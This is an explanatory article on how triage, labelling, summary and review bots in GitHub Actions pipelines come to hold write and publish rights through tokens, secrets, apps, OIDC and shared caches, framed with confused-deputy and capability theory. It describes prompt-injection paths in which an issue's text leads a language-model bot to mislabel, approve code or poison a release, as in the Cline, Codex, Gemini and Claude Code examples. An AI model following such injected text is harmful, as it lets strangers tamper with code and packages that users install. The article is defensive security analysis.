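# How bots given reading tasks in software pipelines come to hold write and publish authority

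## What a pipeline bot is and which credentials it can hold

A pipeline bot is a program that acts in a software project without a person starting each action. Some are scripts of a few lines, and others contain a language model. Many have reading tasks, which involve reading something and reporting on it, such as sorting new bug reports (triage), attaching labels, summarising a discussion or reviewing a proposed change. These bots run on the same automated system that builds the software and delivers it to users, and jobs on that system are given credentials. A bot with a reading task can therefore end up with credentials that let it change the project's code or publish a new version to everyone who installs it.

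Much of this happens on GitHub, where a very large share of open-source projects keep their code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history, and maintainers, who have permission to change the files. GitHub's automation service is called GitHub Actions.

### From an issue to a published package

A change often begins as an issue, a message that reports a fault or requests a feature. Anyone with an account can open an issue on most public repositories. Someone then writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into the project. Outsiders cannot write to the repository, so they edit their own copy, called a fork, and open the pull request from there. The pipeline builds the software with the edits and runs the tests, people review the result, and a maintainer merges the edits into the default branch, the main line of the code. When enough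 changes have accumulated, a maintainer marks the current state with a version tag. The pipeline then builds the package and uploads it to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, from which users' machines download it.

The last part of a pipeline can run unattended. In npm's example for package authors, pushing a tag that begins with "v" starts a job that fetches the code, installs its dependencies, then builds, tests and publishes the package. A maintainer writing at philna.sh (2026) releases npm packages this way.

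One bot labels the issue when it arrives, another comments on the pull request, and others run the tests. The program that publishes the package is also a bot. GitHub lists labelling new issues, testing pull requests and deploying releases as ordinary uses of Actions. The labeller and the publisher are both files in the same directory of the same repository.

### A labelling workflow, line by line

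That file is a workflow, which lists the jobs to run when a given event happens. *GitHub's Adding labels to issues* contains about the smallest useful one. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened, reopened]
jobs:
  add-label:
    permissions:
      issues: write
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
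          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: gh issue edit "$NUMBER" --add-label triage
```

The lines under `on` name the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. This workflow starts when someone opens or reopens an issue; others start on a pushed commit, a pull request, a comment or a schedule. The only job under `jobs` is `add-label`. A job is a set of steps that run on one runner, the machine that executes them, and `runs-on` specifies a runner with Ubuntu Linux. The `permissions` lines set what the job may do to the repository.

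A step runs either a command or an action, which is a reusable piece of code, often written by a third party. This job's only step is a command. The `env` lines give it the issue's number, the repository's name and a credential, and the `run` line calls GitHub's command-line program to add the label "triage" to the issue.

The workflow file doesn't refer to the issue's title or text, so the bot adds the same label to every issue without reading anything an outsider wrote. Its permissions are also narrow, because once a workflow names any permission, GitHub sets all the unnamed ones to none. A program with this job's token could relabel issues or comment on them, but it could not push code.

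### The workflow token and its scopes

The credential in `GH_TOKEN` is the workflow token, which GitHub calls GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a new one for each job. It gives access only to the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, which is within six hours on GitHub's own runners and can be up to 24 hours on a project's own machines. Changes that a job makes with this token do not start further workflows, except through two events designed for that purpose. This rule prevents endless loops, but it means that a maintainer who wants one bot's work to start another has a reason to use a different credential.

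The token's permissions are divided into scopes, one for each kind of resource, and maintainers can set most of them to read, write or none. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026), which presents a tool for restricting tokens more finely, rates how much harm someone could do by misusing each scope. Its ratings for write access are as follows.

| Rating | Scopes with write access | What a hostile holder could do |
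|---|---|---|
| Critical | `contents`, `deployments` | Change the code, add a backdoor, start or alter deployments |
| High | `pull-requests`, `packages`, `actions`, `security-events` | Merge malicious changes, replace packages hosted on GitHub, alter workflows, hide security alerts |
| Medium | `checks`, `statuses`, `attestations`, `pages`, `artifact-metadata`, `copilot-requests` | Fake test results, tamper with build records, deface the project's website, use up paid AI quota |
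| Low | `issues`, `discussions`, `code-quality` | Post spam or misleading messages, upload false quality reports |

The researchers rate read access low for all but two scopes, which reveal known vulnerabilities. These ratings are their judgements for public repositories, and they treat them as a lower bound for private ones. Some are debatable, such as the high rating for `actions`. They chose it because the scope's holder might modify workflows, but GitHub's example for that scope is cancelling a run. More importantly, the list omits `id-token`, which a job can use to obtain the right to publish to an outside registry.

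The scopes are also coarse. GitHub gives adding a label to a pull request as an example use of `pull-requests: write`, but Moazen and colleagues show that the same permission can be used to approve one. GitHub offers no narrower scope for commenting, so a bot that comments on pull requests can also approve them unless the repository's settings forbid it.

Permissions apply to a whole job, not to individual steps. Moazen and colleagues illustrate this with a job that checks the formatting of documentation in a pull request. The first step fetches the code, then two third-party actions list the changed files and post the findings. Only the last step needs `pull-requests: write`, but all three hold it.

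### Credentials beyond the workflow token

With the right scope, a job can use its workflow token to call language models through GitHub's own services, but not to publish to npm or log in to another company's model service. For those tasks, maintainers save passwords, keys and tokens in GitHub as secrets that workflows can load. A secret gives the same access as the credential inside it, for as long as that credential remains valid. Which jobs can load a secret depends on where the maintainer stores it. According to GitHub, every workflow in a repository can use a repository secret, and an organisation can share one secret among many repositories. A secret that belongs to an environment, such as "production", is available only to jobs that name the environment, and maintainers can require a person's approval first. *GitHub's Secrets* adds that a workflow can read a secret only if its file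 names it. The labeller above names no stored secret, but one more line in its file would give it any secret in the repository.

A personal access token is a credential that lets its holder act as the user who created it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. The newer, fine-grained type can be limited to a few permissions on a single repository. The older "classic" type covers every repository the user owns or can access in an organisation, within the broad scopes chosen for it. Either type can be created without an expiry date, though GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year. A maintainer who stores a classic token for one project's triage bot may therefore give that bot write access to a dozen other projects.

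Commercial review bots are often GitHub Apps, which are programs registered with GitHub under their own identity. The owner of a repository installs the app and grants it permissions. The app then requests a token from GitHub that expires after one hour. According to GitHub, the token covers every repository and permission in the installation unless the app requests a narrower one. The expiry limits how long a stolen token can be used, but it hardly limits the app, which can request another.

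The newest kind of credential requires no stored password. Under a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), GitHub issues a job a signed identity token that states which repository, workflow, branch and event the job belongs to. The job presents this token to an outside service. If the details match what the service's customer registered beforehand, the service returns a working credential that lasts only for the job. The sample identity token in *GitHub's OpenID Connect* expires five minutes after it is issued. To request an identity token, a job needs the `id-token: write` permission, which, despite its name, doesn't let the job change anything in the repository.

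Registries use this exchange for what they call trusted publishing. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes how PyPI checks the identity token and returns a short-lived token that works only for projects that trust that workflow. npm added trusted publishing in July 2025. On both registries, the workflow's identity serves as a publish credential, which is a token or identity that lets its holder release a package to users.

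GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says the new credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". That claim concerns theft, but code already running inside the publishing job doesn't need to steal a credential, because any step in the job can request an identity token. npm checks the repository, the name of the workflow file and, optionally, the environment. Since September 3, 2026, new npm configurations have allowed only staged publishing by default, in which the workflow uploads a release and a maintainer approves it with a second factor before users can install it. Maintainers can still enable direct publishing.

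The credentials a job receives also depend on its trigger. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary trigger, GitHub normally limits the job's token to read access and withholds the stored secrets. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, responds to the same pull requests, but GitHub (2026) warns that its jobs run with the main repository's token, secrets and cache access. The read-only limit applies only to pull requests, so an issue opened by a stranger starts the labeller with its write permission intact.

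### Caches and artifacts

GitHub's runners start each run as fresh machines, so jobs need a separate place to store shared files. An artifact is a file that a run produces and keeps, such as a test log or a finished build. *GitHub's Workflow artifacts* describes artifacts as a way to pass data to another job in the same workflow. A cache holds files that many runs need and that rarely change, mostly downloaded dependencies, so later runs can skip the download.

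Different workflows can share a cache, so a labelling job and a release job may use the same one. *GitHub's Dependency caching* states that sharing depends on the branch or tag, "not on the identity of the workflow or job". A job that loads a cache gets the files exactly as an earlier job left them. In an attack known as cache poisoning, someone gets altered files into the cache through the labelling job, and the release job may then load and run them.

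No scope in the `permissions` block governs caches. Until June 2026, a job started by any event could write to them, including the labeller above with its single low-risk permission. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job that shares the default branch's cache can now read that cache but not write to it if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts the job. npm's sample release workflow goes further and turns caching off. The attack on the coding assistant Cline, in which an issue's text led to an unauthorised release, used a cache.

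### Language models and prompt injection

Unlike the labeller above, a bot with a language model acts on the meaning of the text it reads, so people can persuade it to do things through that text. Much of the text in a public project is untrusted input, meaning text or code from people with no rights in the project. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes bots that triage issues, review pull requests, edit code and help with releases. Many run in agentic workflows, where the model can use tools such as a shell or GitHub's interface, with whatever files, token permissions and outside credentials its job has.

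Their main example is a simplified version of the issue labeller in OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. When someone opens an issue, the first job puts the title and body in a prompt with the maintainers' instruction to choose suitable labels. The job is set to let any GitHub user start the model. A second job extracts the labels from the model's answer and adds them to the issue with the same `gh issue edit` command as in the simple labeller.

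The prompt now contains the maintainers' instructions and a stranger's words in one stretch of text. Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows instructions in text it was given as data. The stranger can write these instructions in ordinary sentences, without programming. In the Codex example, they could lead the model to use its own tools in a way the maintainers never intended, or to return an answer that the second job's script acts on. The amount of harm depends on the tools and credentials available.

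### What each task needs

Set against the scopes, the common reading tasks need little.

| Task | What the bot produces | Smallest sufficient permissions | Rating of the write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling issues | Labels | `issues: write` | Low |
| Triage | Labels and comments on issues | `issues: write` | Low |
| Summarising | A comment, or text in the run's log | `issues: write` or `discussions: write`; read access if the summary stays in the log | Low, or none |
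| Review | Comments on a pull request | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: write` | High |

Labelling needs only write access to issues. Review is harder to restrict, because the scope that lets a bot comment on a pull request also lets it approve one. No task in the table needs `contents: write`, `id-token: write` or a stored publish credential. A bot that uses a language model usually needs one more secret, an API key for its model provider. Someone who steals that key can run up charges but can't use it to change the code.

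Even these figures are higher than a model's own job requires. *GitHub's Permissions*, part of the documentation for its product GitHub Agentic Workflows, describes a design in which the model runs with read access and separate jobs do the writing. A triage workflow in a repository hosted by Apache, the open-source foundation, declares only `issues: read`, although its instructions tell the model to label and comment on each issue. Read access is not enough to attach a label, so a different job must add it.

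## The confused deputy, and the difference between permission and authority

The model's job in the Apache workflow can do more than its list of permissions shows, because its output determines what another job writes. Computer scientists were studying this gap between permission and authority decades before pipeline bots existed. One form of it, the confused deputy, got its name from an incident in which a billing file was lost.

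### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, was kept in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.

Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing,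 the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote that code, and some people with proper access to SYSX might want their output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler each time a new one appeared. In the operating system's rules, every added clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and every added restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening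 a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

Hardy says the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". The customer lent it the right to write the customer's files, and the license gave it the right to write in SYSX. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which right it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy. He also points out that the debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they granted the license, though nobody had edited it. A maintainer who adds a permission to an old workflow can cause the same kind of fault in steps that nobody has changed for years.

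Tymshare's own fix was to add a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing which of its two rights to use before opening a file. A request for BILL under the customer's hat then failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of rights besides file access, each with its own mechanism.

### Least privilege, and least of what

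The compiler could write every file in SYSX, though it needed to write only one. Tymshare had therefore broken the principle of least privilege, which was already in print. The usual source for the principle is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), state it as the requirement that everything in a system run with the minimal set of privileges its task needs.

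If the compiler had been licensed to write only to STAT, the billing records would have been safe. But Hardy notes that a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. For bots too, least privilege reduces the damage someone can do by misleading them, but it doesn't make them any harder to trick into misusing the rights they keep.

The principle is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), ask whether it means least permission or least authority, and find "an enormous difference" between the two. They use permission to mean what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, and the system's rules allow her to, Bob has the authority to read the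 file without the permission. A list of Bob's permissions would not show that he has this authority.

Bob's authority depends on who holds which permissions and on how the programs behave. If Alice never forwards anything, Bob can't read the file. An analyst who doesn't know what Alice will do can still work out an upper limit from the permissions alone by assuming that every program passes on whatever it can. Miller and Shapiro call this limit an arrangement-only bound. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter bound.

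### Whether a right can leak

Permissions can be recorded in a table called an access matrix, which has a row for each subject (an active party such as a program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added commands that change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One of their commands lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

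They then asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. They called a table safe for that right if no sequence could. Since an owner can always give a right to others, they advised removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question.

No algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. To prove this, Harrison and colleagues built a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside an access matrix. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next square. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject for the square being read also has a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Commands imitate the machine's moves one at a time, so the right that represents the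 final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks could therefore determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do that.

This result does not rule out algorithms that decide the question for a particular system or a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading it to mean that nobody can ever decide the question, though Miller and Shapiro say people often do. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but they concede that such systems are unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. An algorithm also exists for systems in which no command can create anything new, but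 it would probably take exponential time.

### Graphs that a program can check quickly

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the commands in advance. It represents a system as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another point can copy any right that point holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another point can give it any right the subject holds. Two other rules create new points and remove rights.

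One point can eventually acquire a right over another if and only if a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects it to someone who has that right. Where an arrow joins two subjects directly, its direction doesn't matter, because cooperating subjects can pass rights either way. A program can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988), notes that this is true even when there is no limit on how many new objects the subjects can create. The tradeoff for this speed is a coarse model, in which a subject that can grant any right to another point can grant it every right it holds.

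The take and grant rules only move permissions, but a labelling job can cause a bad release without having permission to publish. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) added rules for information that moves while the permissions stay where they are. In its example, a user called Baker can't read a file belonging to Charlie, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads it there. Baker has acquired the contents de facto (in fact) without any de jure right (a right in law) to the file. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between authority and permission from this distinction between de facto and de jure, though Bishop and Snyder used "authority" for what Miller and Shapiro call permission.

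Bishop and Snyder's rules trace who can end up reading what. An attack on a release runs the other way, from an outsider's text into the package, so the question is who can end up writing to what. They show that the same mathematics answers it if "read" and "write" change places throughout. Two of the resulting rules are enough for a pipeline:

- If one program can write to an object and a second program reads that object, the first can in effect write to the second.
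- If a program can write to a second program, and that program can write to some further thing, the first can in effect write to that thing as well.

### A bot's authority as its reach

For a pipeline, the definition of authority can therefore be quite simple. A bot's authority is the union of the permissions of every program it can influence, directly or through others. One program influences another if it can change something that the other reads and acts on, such as a file it runs, the text in its prompt or the event that starts it. Write P(x) for the permissions of program x, and R(b) for the set containing bot b and every program that a chain of influence connects to it. The bot's authority A(b) is then

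A(b) = ⋃ P(x), taken over every x in R(b).

Suppose a repository has a labelling job with a language model that can run commands. The job may edit issues, and it can write to the repository's cache, as any job could before GitHub's change in June 2026. A separate release job loads that cache, builds the package and uploads it. The registry accepts the upload because a maintainer has registered the release job as a trusted publisher. The chain looks like this:

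```
issue text -> labelling job -> cache -> release job -> registry -> users
```

The labelling job can write to the cache and the release job reads it, so by Bishop and Snyder's first swapped rule above, the labelling job can in effect write to the release job. The release job can write to the package on the registry, so by the other rule the labelling job in effect can too. If the model follows instructions in the issue's text, whoever wrote the issue can in effect write to the package through the labelling job.

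The maintainer can cut the link with one edit to the release workflow, making it download its dependencies afresh instead of loading the cache.

| Party | Permissions | Authority before the cut | Authority after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who opens an issue | Open an issue | Open and edit issues, write to the cache, read the code, release a version to users | Open and edit issues, write to the cache |
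| Labelling job | Edit issues, write to the cache | Edit issues, write to the cache, read the code, release a version to users | Edit issues, write to the cache |
| Release job | Read the code, upload a version | Read the code, release a version to users | Read the code, release a version to users |
| Registry | Make this package's uploads available to users | Release a version to users | Release a version to users |

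The labelling job has the same permissions and the same workflow file in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only that file can't tell whether the bot can reach the package. The job nearly satisfies least privilege in both cases if that means least permission, since labelling needs `issues: write`. But it has far more authority than labelling needs until the maintainer edits a different file. The Cline attack followed a broadly similar path.

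The definition can overstate a job's authority. The registry's software can change every package it hosts, so a mechanical union would add all of them to the labelling job's authority. In practice the registry accepts only this one package from this job, so the table lists no others. This is the tighter kind of bound that Miller and Shapiro describe, because it takes a program's behaviour into account. Staged publishing on npm narrows the job's authority further, to submitting a version for a maintainer's approval, unless the maintainer approves it without looking closely.

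The answer can also be too small, which seems the more dangerous mistake. The union is only as complete as the list of links, and nobody declares most of them. For example, a labelling job that can comment on issues can influence any other bot that reads those comments.

Bishop and Snyder assume that every subject cooperates fully, and admit that this is pessimistic. They suggest counting how many subjects must take part, since a transfer that needs many collaborators is less likely to happen. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, shows how to find the smallest number needed to transfer a right. A high count is some reassurance when the collaborators are people, who would have to be persuaded. It matters much less in a pipeline, because the release job loads the cache automatically on every run.

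### What capabilities fix

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define one as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. Most systems instead keep an access control list with each resource, stating who may use it. When a program gives such a system a name, such as BILL, the system checks whether any of the program's rights allows the access. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, because the program uses a right without selecting it.

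Two Unix commands that copy a file, both taken from Miller and Shapiro, show the difference:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over files. In the other command, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs access only to those two files, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all the user's rights.

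If Tymshare's system had used capabilities, the compiler would have held a capability for STAT, and each customer would have passed it another for the debugging output. The customer who wanted to overwrite BILL would have had no capability for that file to pass. STAT would also have been safe, and the compiler would have needed no rules about names.

The simple labeller described earlier works like `cp`. It receives an issue number in one variable and, in another, a token that can edit every issue in the repository. This does no harm because GitHub supplies the number. If a language model chose the number, a stranger could write an issue that led the bot to edit a different one, and the token would allow it. The attempt would fail if the bot instead held a capability for only the new issue.

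Capabilities would also have made the cache link explicit. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, two unconnected programs can't become connected unless something already connected to both introduces them. The labelling job and the release job would share a cache only if somebody had deliberately given it to both. On GitHub they shared it by default. But if a maintainer did connect them, the capability to read the cache would not protect the release job from what the labelling job had put there.

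### When a model misuses a right it holds

Suppose a review bot has a capability that lets it comment on and approve exactly one pull request. The author of the pull request includes text that persuades the model to approve bad code. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The bot has named the correct pull request and used a right that the maintainers meant it to have. Because the name and the right were never separated, the capability does not prevent the approval.

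Hardy's remedy worked because the compiler's programmers could decide in advance which capability served which purpose. Statistics would always go through one and debugging output through the other, whatever a customer typed. Miller and colleagues say that any deputy has to keep track of which right serves which purpose. But a language model works out the purpose again on each run, from a prompt that includes the stranger's text. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) says that the technology inherently doesn't distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

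*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a system of narrow, purpose-bound capabilities. A monitor that checks which capability a program uses, but not the content or quantity of what it sends, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the program may write to and outsiders can observe, such as a public comment thread. The monitor cannot distinguish a comment that summarises a bug from one that contains a password, so it has to allow both or block both.

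Another approach compares the bot's rights with those of whoever made the request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access something the requesting user is not allowed to access, such as a table of all employees' salaries. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) extends the idea to chains of programs, which may hold rights from several unrelated sources. Its rule is that no later step may use a right that the original request did not carry.

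That rule works for the salaries but is awkward for triage. A stranger who opens an issue has no right to label it, so the bot does it for them. If the stranger counts as the requester, the rule forbids the bot's ordinary work. If the maintainer who installed the workflow counts as the requester, the rule permits every label, including one the stranger manipulated the model into applying. Either way, the rule can't separate good labels from bad ones, because the bot applies both with the same right.

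Capability researchers developed an answer for ordinary programs. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) posed a puzzle to a capability mailing list. Alice has a set of files, and a service run by Bob tells her which of them to update. If Bob is malicious, he can name a file that she shouldn't overwrite. Gernot Heiser called this "a malicious trustee" rather than a confused deputy, because Alice had let Bob decide what happened to all her data. Karp's solution was to give Bob capabilities for only the files he should be able to choose. Bob could still damage those files, but no others. Mike Stay objected that this would not keep the files' contents correct, and that the capability would also have to check what Bob wanted done. Karp answered that correct results were a separate matter, and that he was asking only whether Bob could get Alice to write to the wrong file.

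A bot's designer should treat its language model as a program that may turn hostile, and choose the model's rights on that assumption. Miller and Shapiro describe placing small, simple programs between a resource and an untrusted program of any complexity, to pass on only certain requests. The labelling bot could have a capability that adds one label from a fixed list to one issue. A successful injection would then produce a wrong label, which a maintainer can remove in a few seconds. *DelegateGuard* proves that narrowing rights at each handover stops a program from gaining rights it was not given and from sending data to destinations outside its grant.

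This works well for labelling, where a bot with only the rights it needs can cause no more than a nuisance. It works less well for reviewing, because a small program can check that a label is on a list but can't check that a pull request deserved approval. The maintainers wanted the model to make that judgement. Unless they use the repository's settings to stop the bot from approving pull requests, they have to accept the risk or do without the bot. The NCSC's advice, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce both the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

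## How a reading job comes to hold write and publish rights

To limit the harm a misled bot can do, a maintainer has to know which rights the bot holds, and the workflow file often doesn't list them all. Some come from a settings page, an app or a registry. People chose those settings for sensible reasons, but usually without a triage bot in mind.

### The default token permissions

If a workflow has no `permissions` lines, its token gets the default permissions set in the repository's settings. Moazen and colleagues take their example of a job that checks documentation from activeadmin, a framework for building admin pages. They point out that the project's original file has no `permissions` lines. A reviewer can't tell from that file whether its steps may change the code.

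For years, GitHub workflows had write access to every scope by default. When GitHub introduced the `permissions` key in April 2021, it also let administrators change that default to read access to the repository's contents, but it left write access as the initial setting. This was convenient because a new workflow could label issues or push commits without any setup.

In March 2021, GitHub began giving a read-only token and no secrets to workflows started by Dependabot, its bot for updating dependencies, so that a malicious dependency couldn't steal credentials. GitHub warned that workflows that wrote to the repository would fail, and directed maintainers who needed write access or secrets to `pull_request_target`, a more privileged trigger, and to a security guide. After many complaints, GitHub began letting maintainers restore write access through the `permissions` key on October 11, 2021.

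On February 2, 2023, GitHub called the old default "too permissive" and changed it to read-only, but only for some newly created accounts and repositories. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories all kept their settings.

| Created after the change | Default token |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Read-only |
| Organisation in an enterprise | Same as the enterprise |
| Organisation outside an enterprise | Read-only |
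| Repository in an organisation | Same as the organisation |
| Repository in a personal account | Read-only |

A repository created today in an organisation from 2020 therefore still starts with a write token, unless someone has changed the organisation's setting. In June 2023, GitHub said that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they didn't need, and released a tool to recommend narrower permissions.

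Owners have a practical reason to keep the old default. Switching to read-only breaks every workflow that needs more access and doesn't declare it, as Houwing (2025) points out in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*. Nx, a build tool, still had the old default in 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of it. They got in through a workflow that only had to copy a pull request's title and description into a file, but its token could write to the whole repository.

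According to GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can also give a workflow more permissions than the read-only default by editing its file. A reviewer can at least see that kind of increase.

### One token for every step

Declaring permissions makes them visible, but every step in the job still shares them. Suppose one step labels a pull request and the next runs a third-party spelling checker. The checker can use the workflow token even if only the labeling step mentions it in the file. GitHub warns that an action can get the token even if the workflow never passes it along. The action's author can arrange this by making the token the default value of one of the action's inputs.

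GitHub chose this design, and it makes workflows easier to write because steps can share files and settings. A maintainer can work around the design by putting each step in its own job, but jobs don't share a working environment, so the maintainer has to pass data between them explicitly. Moazen and colleagues note that giving one step a narrower personal token doesn't help, since that step can still reach the job's token.

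Even a careful maintainer may be unable to give a job only the permissions it needs. For example, one action that lists changed files needs `pull-requests: read` when a pull request starts the job, but no permission when a pushed commit does. If the job responds to both events, a single `permissions` block has to grant `pull-requests: read` even for pushes, which don't need it.

In the same way, maintainers can give a stored secret to steps that don't need it. In nx's release workflow, they put the npm token in the settings for the whole job, so the build commands could read it, not just the publishing command. Houwing recommends passing such a token only to the publishing step. A reviewer can see this problem in the workflow file if they know that a line at the top of a job applies to everything below it.

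### Copied example workflows

Many maintainers start with a triage bot. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls issue triage the "hello world" of agentic workflows and says that other vendors also use it as their starter example. GitHub (2025) promotes its own AI labeller as needing no extra API key and points to a template for building something similar. *Project Summary*, from the search software company Elastic, gives a command that downloads an example workflow straight into the project's workflow directory, which can take seconds. The example may be sound, but a maintainer can install it without opening it, in which case the vendor has chosen the trigger and the permissions.

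One such template, `summary.yml` from GitHub's official collection of starter workflows, accounts for many of the vulnerable workflows in Wang and colleagues' study of agentic workflows. When someone opens an issue, a language model summarises it and the job posts the summary as a comment. The template placed the model's answer directly in the text of a shell command, so a manipulated answer could itself run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the fix did not carry over to existing copies. Wang and colleagues report that 93 of the 519 workflows their scanner flagged reused the earlier version.

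The researchers identify the template and say that the 93 workflows inherited its flaw. The shared file name alone would be weak evidence of that. Seven of the 26 cases in which maintainers replied to the researchers also involve files called `summary.yml`, and all seven pass an issue's text through the same GitHub action for calling a model.

The template granted only `issues: write`, read access to the code, and permission to call a model. But until GitHub restricted cache writes in June 2026, the same file could give an attacker a way to reach a published package if the repository's release job loaded the shared cache, though elsewhere it might be only a nuisance.

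Google's example triage workflow had a different fault. One job asked its Gemini model for issue numbers and labels, and a second job applied the labels. The second job checked that the labels were valid but not that the numbers belonged to issues the model was supposed to triage. A stranger could therefore open an issue that led the bot to relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 workflows copied this example or a close variant before Google fixed it, according to Wang and colleagues.

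Anthropic's example triage workflow for its Claude Code action, which runs a coding agent in a workflow, explicitly let anyone start the agent. By default, only people with write access to the repository can do so, but strangers open many of the issues a triage bot has to handle. According to a comment beside the setting, triage required this change if people without write access open issues. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that many repositories inherited the setting. Anthropic warned in its security documentation that the setting was a significant risk, suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions. A reviewer who read only the workflow file would have missed that warning but seen the comment explaining why the setting was needed.

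### Apps with one set of permissions

The Claude Code action can also get its access from a GitHub App, in which case the `permissions` lines do not reliably show what the bot can do. Anthropic's default workflow lists four read permissions and `id-token: write`. The job sends its identity token to Anthropic's server, which returns a token belonging to the app. RyotaK explains that the action uses the app's token unless the maintainer supplies a different one.

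| Resource | In the workflow file | With the app's token |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read | Read and write |
| Issues | Read | Read and write |
| Pull requests | Read | Read and write |
| Discussions | Not listed | Read and write |
| Workflow files | Not listed | Read and write |

In this setup, `id-token: write` lets the bot's job obtain a token that can change the code. That line is the only hint of this in the file, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the bot has no way to make changes.

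Anthropic chose the app's permissions, and the repository's owner accepted them when installing it. A single set of permissions is convenient because people use the same app to triage issues, review code and write changes, and writing changes requires write access. The owner approves the app once, and a later workflow that only answers questions receives the same rights as one that edits code. RyotaK also found ways for outsiders to obtain the app's token, and Anthropic has fixed them.

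Maintainers can avoid the app's broad rights by giving the action the workflow token instead, as Anthropic's triage example does. The `permissions` lines then describe what the agent's token can do. The example let strangers trigger the bot but gave it a narrower token than the default workflow, which did not let strangers trigger it.

### Stored tokens put to new uses

A maintainer may need a longer-lived credential than the workflow token to let one bot's work start another, or to run a long job. GitHub recommends a personal access token or another method for jobs that last more than 24 hours. Some of GitHub's own AI tools also required a personal token. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* reports that the company dropped this requirement for its agentic workflows in June 2026. GitHub has also dropped it for the command-line version of its Copilot assistant. Neither change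 deletes the tokens that maintainers had already stored.

Someone adding a summary bot can reuse a stored token by naming its secret in the workflow file, which is quicker than creating a narrower token. GitHub presents organisation secrets as a way to avoid keeping duplicates. A reviewer reading the workflow file sees only the secret's name, not whose account the token belongs to, which other repositories it covers or when it expires.

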